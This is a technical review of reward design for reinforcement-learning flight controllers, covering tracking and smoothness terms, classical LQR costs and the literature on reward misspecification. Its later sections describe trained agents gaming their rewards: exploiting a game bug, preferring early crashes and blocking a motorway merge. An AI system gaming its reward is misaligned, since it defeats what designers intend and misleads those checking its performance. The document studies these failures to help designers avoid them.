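Marquis and Farhood take the FiLM exception as a sign that this design depends less on dense shaping. A possible reason is that a single network has to learn different responses for different jammed surfaces, and what it learns from one fault can undo what it learned from another. A network that rescales itself for each fault should have less of this problem, and could perhaps learn from a weaker reward signal. But this doesn't explain why they name only FiLM as an exception, since LoRA, their other two-network design, also adapts to the fault.

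## How the terms of the reward shape the way the aircraft flies

The dense reward that Marquis and Farhood used for their model Cessna combines nine tracking terms with a cost for how the aircraft uses its controls. For each tracking error e, the aircraft earns

k₁ · exp(−k₂ · |e|)

at every step. The constant k₁ is the most that the term can contribute, and k₂ determines how fast the reward falls as the error grows. Marquis and Farhood chose both according to how far they would allow the aircraft to depart from steady flight.

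| Error | Maximum reward per axis | Error at which 37 per cent of it remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position, three axes | 0.5 | 2.7 m |
| Roll, pitch and course angles | 0.2 | 11° |
| Roll, pitch and yaw rates | 0.1 | 57° per second |

An aircraft with no error earns 2.4 points per step. Position accounts for 1.5 of them, because following the path is the main purpose. The errors are relative to what the path requires at that moment. In the tightest turns, with a radius of 50 metres, the aircraft has to bank about 42 degrees, so level wings would be an error.

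Marquis and Farhood report no training runs with individual tracking terms removed, so any claim about how the aircraft would fly without one of them is an inference from the reward formula.

### Position, attitude and rotation rate

Along each axis, the position term gives 0.35 points at 1 metre of error, 0.08 at 5 metres and 0.01 at 10 metres. Without the position terms, an aircraft pushed 8 metres to one side by a gust would gain no reward by returning, and under a banded reward it could even lose some. With the dense position terms, it should return. By a rough calculation with a discount factor of 0.99, a smooth four-second return with up to 14 degrees of bank loses about 12 points of angle and rate reward and gains about 25 points of position reward.

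This guidance disappears farther out. At 20 metres the position term is worth 0.0003 points, so the agent can learn to return from there only through episodes in which it got back by chance. Training episodes end at 25 metres, so this dense reward has much the same weakness as a sparse one over more than half of the permitted distance.

The angle terms matter because position responds late. Ten degrees of unwanted bank immediately lowers the reward by 0.12 points, while the sideways drift it causes is only 3.5 centimetres after 0.2 seconds, which lowers the reward by 0.006 points. Without the roll term, the reward would still penalise the bank through position error, but this penalty would come many steps after the commands that caused it, so the agent would probably learn more slowly and weave more.

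Marquis and Farhood included the rotation rates to make training more stable. These terms probably help because their scale is wide. An untrained policy that lets the aircraft tumble at 60 degrees per second earns almost nothing for its angles or position, but it earns slightly more if the tumbling slows to 50, so it can start learning before it can follow any path. Later in training, the same terms discourage swinging back and forth across the path, much as the derivative term does in a PID controller.

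### Course instead of yaw

Yaw is the direction the nose points, and course is the direction the aircraft moves over the ground. They are the same in still air. With a wind of 5 m/s straight across the path, an aircraft flying at 21 m/s has to point about 14 degrees into the wind to stay on it, which pilots call crabbing. In a steady wind, the aircraft still meets the air head-on and moves sideways only relative to the ground.

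A yaw term would penalise the crabbing aircraft even if it were exactly on its path. The aircraft would earn 0.06 points per step for yaw instead of 0.20, the same loss as flying 0.9 metres to one side. The policy could recover some of this by lowering the upwind wing and applying opposite rudder to point the nose along the path, but this would add drag and reduce the roll reward. Training would settle on a compromise between these ways of flying that serves no purpose the designers intended.

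Marquis and Farhood avoid the conflict by rewarding course. Their simulated course measurement is also less noisy than the yaw measurement, with a typical error of about 1 degree instead of 6, so the policy has better information about the quantity being rewarded.

If the example aircraft literally held a heading at 20 m/s, the same wind would push it 300 metres sideways in a minute. Course is therefore the better target until just before touchdown. At that point, a reward for course alone would make the aircraft land with its wheels at an angle to the runway, so the designers would have to add a yaw term for the last second or two.

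### The cost of using the controls

Two further terms depend on the commands instead of the tracking errors. The first uses the control margin m, which is 1 when a control is at its setting for steady flight and 0 when it reaches its stop. Each of the four controls adds

0.02 · ln(m + 0.000001)

to the reward. This costs 0.014 points when half of the margin remains, 0.046 points at a tenth, and 0.28 points at the stop. The policy can therefore use most of a control's travel almost for free, but holding it against the stop costs as much as flying about 2.2 metres off the path.

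A logarithmic barrier term in the reward penalizes aileron deflection near the stop. Without it, the policy could leave an aileron at full deflection whenever that improved tracking slightly, and the aileron couldn't deflect any further when the next gust arrived. A pure logarithmic barrier would become infinitely negative at the stop, but a small constant inside the logarithm keeps the penalty finite, so the policy may still use full deflection if the tracking reward justifies it.

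Early in training, the barrier can give the agent an incentive to end the episode sooner. With three controls at their stops, it subtracts 0.83 points per step, which can be more than a tumbling aircraft receives for tracking. Every further step then lowers the return. A large enough crash penalty would remove this incentive.

The other term subtracts 0.2 times the squared change in the commands since the previous step. Squaring the change favours gradual movement. For example, moving the elevator by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) in one step reduces the reward by 0.008 points, while spreading the same movement evenly over four steps reduces it by 0.002 in total.

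Marquis and Farhood measure surface deflections in radians and throttle in revolutions per second, so the formula, taken literally, penalizes one extra revolution per second as much as moving a surface by one radian (about 57 degrees). Either the training code scales the commands first, or this term restrains the throttle far more than the control surfaces.

### Why learned controllers shake the control surfaces

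Suppose the example aircraft's elevator flips between 20 degrees up and 20 degrees down at every step. The nose has too much inertia to follow a force that reverses every 0.04 seconds, so the pushes nearly cancel and the aircraft flies almost as if the elevator were still. The tracking reward hardly changes, so training on tracking alone does little to stop the flipping.

Training can even favour such behaviour. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) set up a problem in which an agent's action directly moves a point that it must bring to a target. The ideal action equals the remaining distance. The agents instead learned something close to a switch between large actions in opposite directions, and oscillated around the target. Agents that learned this behaviour early in training appeared unable to unlearn it.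 Mysore and colleagues also found that networks seem more prone to such behaviour when they act much faster than the system can respond.

On a real aircraft, sensor noise makes the policy's commands jitter more. If the policy's output changes steeply with its input, a measurement that jitters by a fraction of a degree produces commands that jitter by many degrees. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the policy's response to real changes in the state from its response to noise, which is at most the policy's steepness multiplied by how fast the noise changes.

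A servo that reverses 25 times a second wears down its gears, heats up and drains the battery. Mysore and colleagues observed similar oscillation in a quadrotor flown by Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller. Its designers had built an elaborate reward to get smooth control in simulation, but its motor commands still oscillated on the real drone. The drone drew 22.87 amps on average, compared with 8.07 under a tuned PID controller that tracked the pilot's commands about equally well. Such oscillation could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable.

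Mysore and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, filtering the commands, on their simple target problem. The results ranged from slight overshoot to a complete loss of control, depending on the filter. A filter delays the response, and the network had never trained with that delay. Training with the filter in place worked on some simple tasks when the network also received past states, but the researchers couldn't get it to work on the drone.

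### Penalising changes in the reward or in the policy

A penalty in the reward, like the one Marquis and Farhood use, affects the policy indirectly. The agent has to discover through noisy estimates of the return that calmer commands score better. Mysore and colleagues put the penalty into the policy update itself. Their method, *conditioning for action policy smoothness* (CAPS), subtracts two quantities from the objective that training maximises:

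λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_t₊₁)‖ + λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π(s) is the command that the policy gives in state s, and the λs are weights. The temporal part compares the commands for two successive states. The spatial part compares the command for a state with the command for a slightly altered copy, s̄, as if sensor noise had disturbed the measurement. The algorithm can calculate exactly how each network parameter affects these differences, so it can reduce them without estimating anything from rewards.

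They then flew quadrotors with each version:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (lower is smoother) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal part only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial part only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both parts (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79 per cent compared with Neuroflight, but raised the tracking error by 79 per cent, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. The comparison slightly disadvantages CAPS, because its figures average ten separately trained policies, all fit to fly, while Neuroflight's come from its designers' best policy. Mysore and colleagues also simplified the reward when they added CAPS, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on the drone. *Deep deterministic policy gradient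 with symmetric data augmentation* (2024) mentions that the method was later adapted for two much larger aircraft, the Flying-V and a Cessna Citation.

For small fixed-wing aircraft, Olivares, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free versus Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Fixed-Wing UAV Attitude Control*, compared both remedies in simulation. The aircraft was a Skywalker X8, a flying wing without a rudder, and the controllers had to hold target roll and pitch angles in still air. Besides PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), they trained TD-MPC, which learns a model of the aircraft and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. They measured *actuation fluctuation*, the average change in actuator position from one step to the next. Moderate targets went up to 45 degrees of roll and 25 of pitch, and hard ones up to 60 and 30. In this table, which gives averages over five training runs for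 the learned controllers, lower is better throughout:

| Controller | Tracking error, moderate targets | Fluctuation, moderate targets | Tracking error, hard targets | Fluctuation, hard targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID | 4.20 | 0.07 | 20.10 | 0.17 |
| TD-MPC | 3.81 | 4.37 | 9.10 | 6.02 |
| TD-MPC, reward penalty | 3.58 | 0.54 | 8.09 | 0.60 |
| PPO | 5.29 | 1.98 | 15.78 | 5.54 |
| PPO, reward penalty | 5.78 | 13.78 | 13.80 | 13.48 |
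| PPO, CAPS | 5.05 | 1.47 | 19.17 | 4.56 |
| SAC | 6.64 | 10.07 | 11.15 | 12.00 |
| SAC, reward penalty | 6.54 | 0.50 | 15.14 | 1.20 |
| SAC, CAPS | 6.79 | 0.53 | 12.28 | 1.44 |

On moderate targets, the learned controllers without any remedy moved the surfaces roughly 30 to 140 times as much as PID, and even the best remedy left about seven times as much movement as PID. The most encouraging result is TD-MPC with the penalty, which became both smoother and more accurate and had less than half of PID's error on hard targets. So smoother control doesn't always reduce accuracy, although it did for SAC on hard targets.

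The reward penalty made PPO's fluctuation seven times worse. Olivares and colleagues capped the penalty at 0.5 points per step for SAC and TD-MPC, but lowered the cap to 0.1 for PPO because it never learned to fly with the higher one. By their formula, PPO's penalty stops growing once the commands move by an average of a tenth of their full travel in one step. That may be why the penalty failed to restrain PPO, but it doesn't explain why the fluctuation rose. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier reports that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. The reward here was dense, so sparse rewards can't be the only cause.

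Olivares and colleagues preferred CAPS for PPO and SAC because the same setting worked for both. They used only its temporal part, which improved PPO modestly. CAPS doesn't suit TD-MPC, whose final commands come from planning rather than directly from the policy network.

More recent work questions the spatial part of CAPS. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) objects that artificially altered states may not resemble any the real system would produce, and instead compares states that the system could reach from the same preceding state. Ahn and colleagues drop the spatial part. If two slightly different states can lead to the same next state, the temporal penalty pulls both commands towards the command for that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two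 such commands is at most twice the temporal penalty. They also raise the penalty gradually from zero, so the agent can learn the task before it has to be smooth.

This method was the smoothest of seven methods in nine of ten benchmark comparisons, and it never scored below the untreated policy. It also reduced oscillation on a physical robot. But on Mysore and colleagues' drone, the temporal part alone left the motor signal about seven times rougher than their full method did. Their penalty had a constant weight, and a stronger one that starts from zero might have closed the gap. Until someone flies the newer method on an aircraft, there is little reason to leave out the spatial part when training a policy to fly one.

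The clearest test of removing smoothness terms from the reward comes from humanoid robots. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), removing them helped the robot track target movements but raised the average change between successive commands from 0.54 to 1.46. CAPS alone reduced it only to 0.85. High-frequency movement increased in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips, so the effect hardly depended on what the robot was doing.

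### A different reward for the real aircraft

Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to control six-rotor drones of many shapes and flew it on three of them. Their paper, *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, gives one version of the reward for the simulation results and another for the policies they flew. For flight, they raised the weight on changes in the commands from 0.1 to 0.5 and made the tracking terms less steep.

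The change from the simulation reward to the flight reward appears to be large, although the flight version is described as "slightly smoother". Under the simulation reward, a drone that hovers motionless 10 centimetres from its target loses 10.6 of a possible 37.8 points, or 28 per cent. Under the flight reward, it loses 0.8 of a possible 21.8 points, or 4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from a factor that multiplies the rewards for low speed, slow rotation and correct heading. This factor falls steeply with distance in the simulation version and gently in the flight version.

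Konstantaropoulos and colleagues made the reward less steep to stop the policy from chasing small errors aggressively, and report that this was important for reliable flight. In a simulator with perfect sensors, a policy earns more reward by chasing a 10-centimetre error, but on a real drone part of that error may be noise or delay. The researchers give no flight results for the steeper reward, and they also added noise and delays when training the policy they flew, so it is unknown how much the change in reward contributed.

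### Three flying styles from one training set-up

In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) varied the reward to change the style of flight. They trained three policies to fly a simulated 33-gram quadrotor to a point and hover there: a baseline, a faster "acrobatic" one and a slower "inspection" one. All three used the same network, PPO settings and number of training steps (6 million), and differed only in their reward and termination conditions.

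The reward for horizontal position adds a wide bell curve, which guides the drone from a distance, to a narrow one, which rewards accuracy near the target. This gives the following points per step:

| Horizontal error | Baseline | Acrobatic | Inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 m | 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 m | 0.133 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 m | 0.231 | 0.226 | 0.166 |
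| 0 m | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The acrobatic drone earns almost no position reward until it is close to its target, so it loses more than the baseline drone by approaching slowly. A drone that stays 1 metre away gets 36 per cent of the position reward under the baseline and 1 per cent under the acrobatic version. The acrobatic version also gives a smaller reward for flying slowly and allows higher speeds before an episode ends.

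The inspection drone is the slowest of the three, although beyond half a metre its reward for horizontal position is the same as the acrobatic drone's. Its caution must come from a larger reward for low speed and from tighter limits, which end an episode if the drone exceeds a quarter of the baseline's speed limit, about a fifth of its rotation limit, or 15 degrees of roll or pitch. The penalty on command changes is five times weaker than in the other two versions, which on its own would suggest a less cautious drone. Lagos Suarez and colleagues weakened it to compensate for the tight rotation limit, because a strong penalty combined with tight limits leaves large errors at the target.

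Each policy flew 100 ten-second trials from random starting positions up to 2 metres from the target along each horizontal axis. The acrobatic policy settled fastest and the inspection policy slowest, and all three came within 2 per cent of the target. At least three quarters of the trials had no overshoot in position. In a remark about motor speeds, the paper describes the inspection policy as the fastest to settle, which contradicts these measurements.

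The study shows that a designer can deliberately produce different flying styles, at least in simulation. Because several settings changed together, it doesn't show how much each contributed. The tighter limits also made learning harder at first, and the inspection policy needed about 700,000 steps just to learn to keep an episode going.

### The quadratic cost of classical control

Classical optimal control also derives behaviour from a weighted formula. The usual version, the linear-quadratic regulator, assumes that the aircraft's state x (its deviations from steady flight) changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u contains the commands and the matrices A and B describe the aircraft. The designer then minimises

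J = ∫ ( xᵀQx + uᵀRu ) dt

The matrix Q contains the weights on errors, and R contains the weights on control effort. The solution is a fixed rule, u = −Kx. A computer finds the gains K without any training, by solving a matrix equation in a fraction of a second.

In simple cases the effect of the weights follows from a formula. Suppose the command sets the aircraft's vertical acceleration directly, and the cost is q times the squared height error e plus r times the squared command. The best command is

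u = −√(q/r) · e − √(2·√(q/r)) · de/dt

Making the weight on height error 16 times larger raises the gains from 1 and 1.41 to 4 and 2.83. The aircraft then responds exactly twice as fast, with the same overshoot of about 4 per cent. Lagos Suarez and colleagues also have rules for adjusting their weights, but they had to train a new policy for 6 million steps to see the effect of each adjustment.

A quadratic cost penalises an error of 10 metres 100 times as heavily as an error of 1 metre, so the incentive to return to the path grows with distance, whereas under the exponential reward it fades. Close to the path, the exponential is stricter. If both give the same penalty at 1 metre, the exponential's penalty is about 12 times as large at 10 centimetres, which encourages a policy to keep correcting errors that may be only sensor noise. Designers can use a negative quadratic cost as a reward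 in reinforcement learning, but every step then scores below zero, so a crash that ends the episode can improve the return.

The main advantage of the classical method is a proof of stability. The matrix equation also gives the total cost still to come from any state, xᵀPx. This quantity falls at exactly the rate at which the aircraft incurs cost, and since it can't fall below zero, the errors must decay to zero. The proof assumes that the linear model is correct, the controller knows the whole state, the controls never reach their stops, the commands can influence every unstable motion, and the cost reflects every such motion. A real aircraft meets these conditions only approximately. When they hold, poorly chosen weights make the aircraft sluggish or twitchy but still stable, whereas one poor choice of penalty left Olivares and colleagues' PPO agent unable to fly.

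The value function in reinforcement learning resembles xᵀPx, but it is a network's estimate, learned from samples, and nothing guarantees that it improves steadily along a flight. Discounting weakens the stability argument even when the solution is exact. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and a discount factor γ, the standard proof shows only that errors grow by less than a factor of 1/√γ per step. With γ = 0.99 and 25 steps a second, the proof would allow an error to grow by up to 13 per cent every second.

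## When a high score is not safe flight

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward formula rewards and what the designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the formula without doing what the designers want, such as circling beside the runway for points instead of landing. The mismatch exists once the formula is written, but hacking occurs only if training finds a policy that exploits it.

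### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem as a relation between two reward functions. One is the formula used in training, the proxy, and the other expresses what the designers really want. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

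J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose one policy flies the example aircraft smoothly with a height error of 1.5 metres, and another keeps the error within 0.5 metres by moving the elevator sharply back and forth. With no heading error, the crude formula gives the smooth policy 0.85 points per step and the other 0.95. An owner who has to replace the servos would prefer the smooth policy, so the formula and the owner's preferences form a hackable pair.

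Almost every pair of rewards is hackable by this definition. If the designers allow all policies, including those that act partly at random, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return.

The proof is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random before each flight. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Suppose the agent flies the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected return under each reward rises from its minimum to its maximum, so under each reward, every policy has the same return as some mixture. If a policy matched λ = 0.6 under one reward and λ = 0.8 under the other, the mixture with λ = 0.7 would be better than that policy under the first reward and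 worse under the second, which would make the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so both rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action from the current state alone, and it still holds among policies that nearly maximise the proxy. A useful unhackable proxy always exists if the designers choose from a finite list of policies, but a neural network's weights can vary continuously, so its possible policies don't form such a list. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, so they apply to flight only by analogy.

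Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that prove it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For an autopilot, the reference could be a conventional autopilot such as ArduPlane, and a reward would fail the test if the policy that maximises it flew worse than ArduPlane. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the rewards its method produces pass this test.

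### Other faults that look like reward hacking

An aircraft can fly badly even when its reward function is correct. DeepMind (2020) attributes the exploitation of loopholes to how the task is specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Under that specification, a loophole is a legitimate way to score, so a better algorithm may find more loopholes.

Engineers can narrow down the cause by applying the reward formula to a recording of the bad flight:

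| Fault | Flying during training | Return in training | Return computed from the bad flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspecified reward | Bad | High | High |
| Correct reward, poor learning | Bad | Low | Low |
| Goal that generalises wrongly | Good | High | Low |
| Faulty simulator | Good, but only under false physics | High | Low |

An agent generalises a goal wrongly when it learns to pursue something that only coincided with the real goal in training. If every training episode sets a height of 100 metres, the agent may learn to fly at 100 metres and ignore the commanded height. When the pilot then commands 150 metres, the agent stays at 100 and scores −4 points per step under the crude formula. The formula penalises the error correctly, but the agent had no reason to use the command during training.

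A policy can also fail when an input goes outside its training range. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* by van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), the policy originally received the time since the start of the engagement. On the real aircraft, the software ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The time grew far beyond its training values and the policy became unpredictable, so the researchers removed this input.

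Repeating the bad flight in an accurate simulator distinguishes the last two faults in the table. A policy with a wrongly generalised goal produces the same bad flight in that simulator, while a policy that relied on false physics fails there even under its training conditions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a video game in which an aircraft flies along a river, and rewarded them for surviving without shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the aircraft at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

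Some simulator errors give the agent nothing to exploit. Van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered after their flight tests that their simulator had mixed up two coordinate systems, which made turning about twice as hard as in reality, but their policy had still flown the real aircraft.

Some misspecified rewards look right until conditions change. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose reward depends on software that recognises terrain. The software was not trained on lava, so the reward is arbitrary when the robot meets it. The robot may therefore drive into the lava and still score well, unlike the aircraft that ignored its height command, which scored poorly.

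### When crashing scores better

Suppose the designers subtract 1 point for every step of bad flying and 50 points for a crash, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, flying on badly costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points

so crashing at once scores 50 points more. Crashing later is worse than crashing now: after four seconds, the total is −82. More generally, if each step costs c and a crash costs C, an agent that can't improve its flying does better to crash whenever

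C < c / (1 − γ)

An agent that can recover may also score higher by crashing. Suppose good flying loses 0.1 points per step, because no flight is perfect, and an aircraft close to the ground loses 1 point per step until it recovers and 0.1 afterwards. Recovering scores higher than crashing immediately only if it takes no more than 58 steps, or 2.3 seconds. Even a perfectly trained policy would therefore crash if recovery took three seconds.

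Raising the crash penalty or making the step reward positive changes the result:

| Reward per step of bad flying | Crash penalty | Discount factor | Return from flying on | Return from crashing now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 50 | 0.99 | −100 | −50 |
| −1 | 200 | 0.99 | −100 | −200 |
| −1 | 200 | 0.999 | −1,000 | −200 |
| +0.1 | 50 | 0.99 | +10 | −50 |

A crash penalty of 200 works with a discount factor of 0.99, but fails if a designer raises the factor to 0.999 so that the agent plans further ahead. A larger penalty also discourages landing. If an agent loses 10 points in total by circling well, and a landing ends the episode with no points lost, then with a penalty of 200 trying to land gives a better average score only if the risk of crashing is below 5 per cent. With a penalty of 1,000, the risk must be below 1 per cent. That may be reasonable for a finished autopilot,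 but an agent in training crashes much more often, so it may learn to avoid the runway before it learns to land.

A positive step reward has the opposite fault, because the agent stops receiving it after landing. The agent will stay in the air unless the landing bonus is larger than the step rewards it gives up.

The crude formula for the example aircraft changes sign with distance from the set height, and at 20 metres below it gives −1 point per step. Climbing back at 3 m/s and then flying perfectly has a return of about −4, so the best policy is to recover. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to climb can only fly on for −100 points or crash for −50.

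The choice of units can also determine whether a policy scores higher by ending an episode early. Takase's *Learning Flight Control Skills by Imitating Expert Demonstrations* scores a simulated airliner's pitch control with a formula that includes −15 times the squared pitch error. If the error exceeds 4 degrees, the episode ends and the policy loses 100 points. With angles in radians, an error of 4 degrees loses 0.07 points per step, or about 7 points in total with a discount factor of 0.99, so ending the episode early doesn't raise the score. In degrees, the same error would lose 240 points in a single step, more than the penalty for ending the episode. Takase lists the angles in radians and used this formula only to evaluate policies, not to train them.

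Greco (2026) trained a simulated aircraft to reach a point in the air. The reward function subtracts weighted errors in height, heading, attitude and distance at each step. The aircraft loses 500 points for leaving the permitted altitude band and gains 500 for reaching the point. Over a long episode with a discount factor of 0.99, leaving the band would score higher than staying in it only if the error penalties exceeded 5 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.999, that threshold would fall to half a point per step.

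The reward that van Hamersveld and colleagues used has no separate penalty for hitting the ground. When their aircraft loses sight of its target, it receives a penalty that grows to 1.5 points per step over four seconds, after which the episode ends. The penalty totals about 150 points, before a scaling factor that applies to the whole reward. Hitting the ground ends the episode with no added penalty, so crashing scores better than continuing to search if the aircraft has little chance of finding the target again. But few of the trained policy's simulated failures involved a loss of control, perhaps because its chances of finding the target were usually good enough.

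The researchers found that ending an episode is a weak deterrent. At first, they stopped the simulation when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became large enough to risk a stall, but many episodes ended this way without the agent learning to avoid it. An agent that is flying badly has little future reward to lose, which may explain the result. The researchers then added a penalty that starts at 10 degrees, well before the aircraft stalls.

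### What happens after the target

Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained their policy to fly a 2.9 kg fixed-wing drone into another drone, using a camera in its nose. A training episode ended when the drone came within 3 metres of its target, the distance at which a real interceptor would detonate its charge.

In the first successful flight tests, the camera data included an imaginary stationary target. Video shows the drone passing through the target in five of six attempts. In training, the simulation would have stopped there, but the real drone kept flying. Recorded flight paths show that in three of the attempts it then manoeuvred aggressively to get the target back into view.

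The policy probably responded to each hit as if it were a miss. In training, if the drone passed more than 5 metres from its target, the episode continued and the penalty for losing sight of the target began to grow, so the best response was to turn back quickly. After a hit, the target also disappears behind the drone, and none of the policy's inputs indicates that the task is over.

The training rewards didn't depend on what the drone did after a hit. That doesn't matter for a weapon that destroys itself, but most aircraft have to keep flying. If the example aircraft's episodes end at touchdown, training won't reward the policy for closing the throttle afterward. The designers would have to continue each episode until the aircraft stops, or let other software take over at touchdown.

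The interceptor also swung its rudder from side to side, both in simulation and in flight, so that it yawed visibly even with its wings level. Van Hamersveld and colleagues tried to find out why:

- The swinging might have helped the camera judge distance, but it continued unchanged with a perfect simulated camera.
- It might have acted as an air brake, but the airspeed was about the same without it.
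- It might have helped the drone find a lost target, but the drone seemed to find targets equally well without it.

Replacing the learned rudder commands with a conventional controller did not significantly reduce the interception rate. The researchers suspected that the swinging increased some part of the reward, but could not confirm it. Comparing the full return with and without the swinging would test this more directly, since the interception rate reflects only part of the reward.

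The penalty on abrupt commands was weak. Changing the rudder command by a tenth of its full range in one step lowers the reward by less than 0.004 points, while closing in on the target earns up to 1 point per step. Earlier policies, trained with a milder penalty on angle of attack, had swung the elevator to its limits. The stricter penalty may only have moved the oscillation from the elevator to the rudder.

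### Head-on attacks in a simulated dogfight

In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. Heron Systems' agent defeated seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

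The contest replaced the gun with a cone 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) long and 1 degree wide, and an aircraft damaged its opponent by pointing this cone at it. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, this meant that teams did not have to teach an agent when to fire, a skill for which there is little data. The agent also had perfect information about both aircraft.

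Human pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other or take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 degrees means nose to nose. The simulation included neither rule, and Aviation Week reports that both aircraft routinely broke them. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Heron's agent often scored hits in the first merge, when the two aircraft first meet, typically almost head-on. A nose-to-nose shot breaks the angle rule. At a closing speed of 400 m/s, two aircraft 900 metres apart also meet in just over two seconds.

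These attacks were not necessarily reward hacking. *AI Versus Ace* confirms that Heron used reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether the training reward included separation or shot angles. The contest score doesn't show which, because a team's training reward can differ from it. Under the contest's rules, the agent did what the organisers wanted. The score would be misspecified only for an agent meant to practise with human pilots, who would face head-on attacks that their own rules forbid.

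*AI Versus Ace* also says that the agent had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience. That would make each dogfight last less than a tenth of a second, so the 4 billion probably refers to simulation steps.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Pan and colleagues tested how often a wrong reward leads to worse behaviour. They wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and the river game. They trained agents on each one and measured the results with the true reward. To see whether more capable agents behave worse, they varied the size of the neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

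The wrong rewards were of three types. Some had the right components but the wrong weights, like an autopilot reward that penalises rough control too lightly. Others measured the wrong quantity, like a reward for high airspeed when the aim is a short flight. One measured the right quantity in only part of the environment, like a reward that counts height errors only near the airfield.

| Type of error | Rewards tested | Cases in which the true reward fell |
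| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | 4 | 3 |
| Only part of the environment | 1 | 1 |

There are too few cases to show that wrong weights are generally safer than wrong quantities. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars instead of their average travel time. Small networks merged, which slowed the traffic a little. Large ones stopped the car on the slip road, so its passengers made no progress, but the average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway never had to brake.

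Tests of a small policy may therefore be a poor guide to how a larger one will behave with the same reward. Training a policy for longer can have a similar effect to making it larger. In the river game, when the penalty for jerky movement was too small, the true reward first rose with training and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also found that the wrong and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even when hacking occurred. A designer who checks the reward formula against ordinary flights could therefore find good agreement and still get a bad policy. The researchers then tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. On a scale where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect, their detectors scored between 45 and 89 per cent, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

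### Designing rewards by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward designed this way may suit one learning algorithm, or one set of training settings, and fail with another, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting the reward.

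They tested it on a small grid where an agent has to eat as often as possible, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After they removed rewards that obviously encoded the wrong task, 5,196 remained. They trained agents with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. The rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated.

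The two groups with opposite findings about band rewards for aircraft could therefore each be right about their own set-up. A comparison of two algorithms can also be unfair if the researchers tuned the reward for only one of them.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings for the same kind of task. Sixty-eight per cent overfitted their reward, and 53 per cent wrote one whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. These failures occurred on a small grid, so there is little reason to trust an untested reward for an aircraft.

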